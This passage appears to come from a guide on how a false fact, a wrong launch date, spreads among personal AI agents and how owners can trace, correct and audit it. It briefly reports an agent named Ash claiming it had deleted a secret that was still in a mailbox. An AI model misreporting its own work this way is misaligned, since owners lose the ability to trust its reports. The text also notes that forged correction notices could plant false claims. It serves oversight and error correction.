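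Suppose Ben's agent worked this way. It would record the launch date as 14 March because Ana's agent told it so and it had heard of no later date. From that date, it would infer that it needs a venue on 14 March. It would also record that the room must hold 200 people, based on the guest list. When Ana announces 18 April, Ben's agent would have heard of a later date, so it would drop 14 March and the need for a venue that day. It would keep the room size because the guest list hasn't changed.

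A belief also survives if the agent has a second, independent reason for it. If Ben has a separate dinner with sponsors on 14 March, his agent should keep that evening free even after the launch moves.

Doyle's system also handles beliefs that support only each other. If Dev's agent had told Ana's agent that the launch was on 14 March, each agent could cite the other for the date even after Ana withdrew the note. Doyle required each belief to have support that doesn't depend on the belief itself, so the system would no longer accept either copy of the date.

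Withdrawn beliefs stay in the system, marked as "out". This helps an agent recognise an old belief when somebody who missed the correction sends it again. If the agent had deleted the withdrawn date, 14 March, it could accept it as new information.

Today's personal agents mostly keep sentences in text files, without the reasons a truth maintenance system needs. The software around them could save a message's identifier with each claim taken from it, then list the notes and replies that depend on that message. It would still miss some, such as a summary that the model had blended the date into. The method also only works out what else is affected once a claim is withdrawn, so somebody still has to discover that the date is wrong.

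### Correcting the launch date

Ana should first stop her agent from giving out the old date, since otherwise it can create new copies while she looks for the existing ones. Then she and her colleagues need a list of all the memories and actions based on the note.

| What rests on the note | What to do | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The date in Ana's agent's memory | Mark 14 March as withdrawn and link 18 April to the plan | Ask the agent for the date from another account |
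| Copies held by Ben's, Carla's and Dev's agents | Send each owner and agent a correction notice | Ask each agent for the date in a new conversation |
| The venue booking and deposit | Ben asks the venue to move the booking or return the money | Get the venue's answer in writing |
| The invitation to journalists | Carla sends a correction to everyone who received it | Contact those who don't reply |
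| The date given to the caterer | Dev gives the caterer the new date | Have the caterer repeat it |

A correction notice should identify the original message, give the false claim and its replacement, link to the current source, and ask the recipient to pass the correction on to anyone who received the old claim. Sending only "The launch is on 18 April" isn't enough, because an agent might save it beside the old date and later use the wrong one. The notice also needs proof that it came from Ana's side, or a stranger could spread a false launch date by presenting it as a correction.

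A correction should be confirmed by testing the agent's behaviour. A reply of "I've updated my memory" isn't good evidence, since an agent called Ash reported that it had deleted a secret that was still in the mailbox. If the correction was to a launch date, for example, it's better to ask the agent for the date a day later, in a conversation that doesn't mention the correction.

Withdrawing an error from an agent's memory does not undo what the agent has already done because of it. Ben's agent no longer has a reason to book the venue's room for 14 March, but it has already paid the deposit. Ben can only ask the venue to move the booking, find another use for the room, or accept the loss.

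### Planted questions and marked claims

Owners can look for errors before anyone complains. For example, they can ask the agent questions they already know the answers to, using an account that the agent treats like any other colleague's. Unlike a spot check of sent answers, this can test facts that nobody has asked about yet.

Asking an agent about recent changes is more efficient than asking it random questions, because facts become outdated when something changes. Suppose Ana's agent has 200 saved facts, four of them outdated. Ten questions about randomly chosen facts have only about a 19% chance of covering any of the four. If Ana instead asks about the ten facts that changed most recently, and those include the four outdated ones, she will find them all. If she had asked about the launch date right after editing the plan, she would have caught the outdated January note before Ben's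 agent asked.

Some planted questions should have no answer in the agent's files, to test whether it declines to answer. Others can ask for something the agent has no authority to grant, such as a lower price. These tests need an account that can't trigger a real sale or payment.

A different audit measures how claims spread. The owners set up a test network with copies of the agents and no access to real customers or money. They give one agent a harmless invented claim, such as "the Larch Room has 43 chairs". The unusual number makes the claim easy to recognise after an agent rewords it. A week later, the owners ask every agent how many chairs the room has. They then send a correction and ask again.

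Suppose 8 of 12 agents repeat the claim after a week, and 3 still do after the correction. The correction has cleared 5 copies, and the traces of the other 3 agents should show whether each one never received the notice or ignored it. Xie and colleagues used a meaningless codeword in a similar way to measure spread. Adding a correction also tests how well a real mistake could be fixed.

The owners should not run this audit on their working agents, because even a harmless false claim could end up in somebody's plans. Real errors will probably be harder to trace than the invented claim, which has an unusual number and, like the planted errors in Who&When Pro, a known origin. A real error like "14 March" looks like any other date.

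### When the agents have different owners

All the attribution methods above start with a complete trace of a run known to have failed. To assemble one, Carla would have to ask each owner in turn for their part of the trace, and her search would end at the first owner who refused or had deleted the log. If that owner were Ben, his agent would look like the origin of the error.

Replay is even harder. Canale and Soulis could restore their simulated shop exactly, and their software checked that every earlier result came out the same before it changed anything. Ana can't restore Ben's agent to its state on 20 February, and neither of them can reset the venue's records to before the booking. At most, each owner could replay their own agent with the message it received. A replay could show that Ben's agent would have booked the right day if Ana's agent had said 18 April, but it would need a saved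 copy of the agent's memory from 20 February.

There is also no complete list of the agents that hold the error. Ana's agent knows that it told Ben's, but only Ben's side knows that his agent told Carla's and Dev's. If each agent forwards a correction 90% of the time, an agent five hops away has only a 59% chance of receiving it. If Ana's agent could notify every holder directly, each would have a 90% chance, but Ana would need to know who they are, and Ben may not want to give her his list of suppliers. He could instead forward the correction himself and report only numbers, for example that his agent told two others and both have confirmed the new date.

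Ben doesn't have to do even that, because Ana controls only her own agent and can only send his a request. People who often rely on each other's agents could agree in advance to record who received each date, price or promise, to forward corrections, and to answer when someone asks whether a correction arrived. Such an agreement wouldn't cover the journalists who received the invitation, so Carla would still have to contact them herself.
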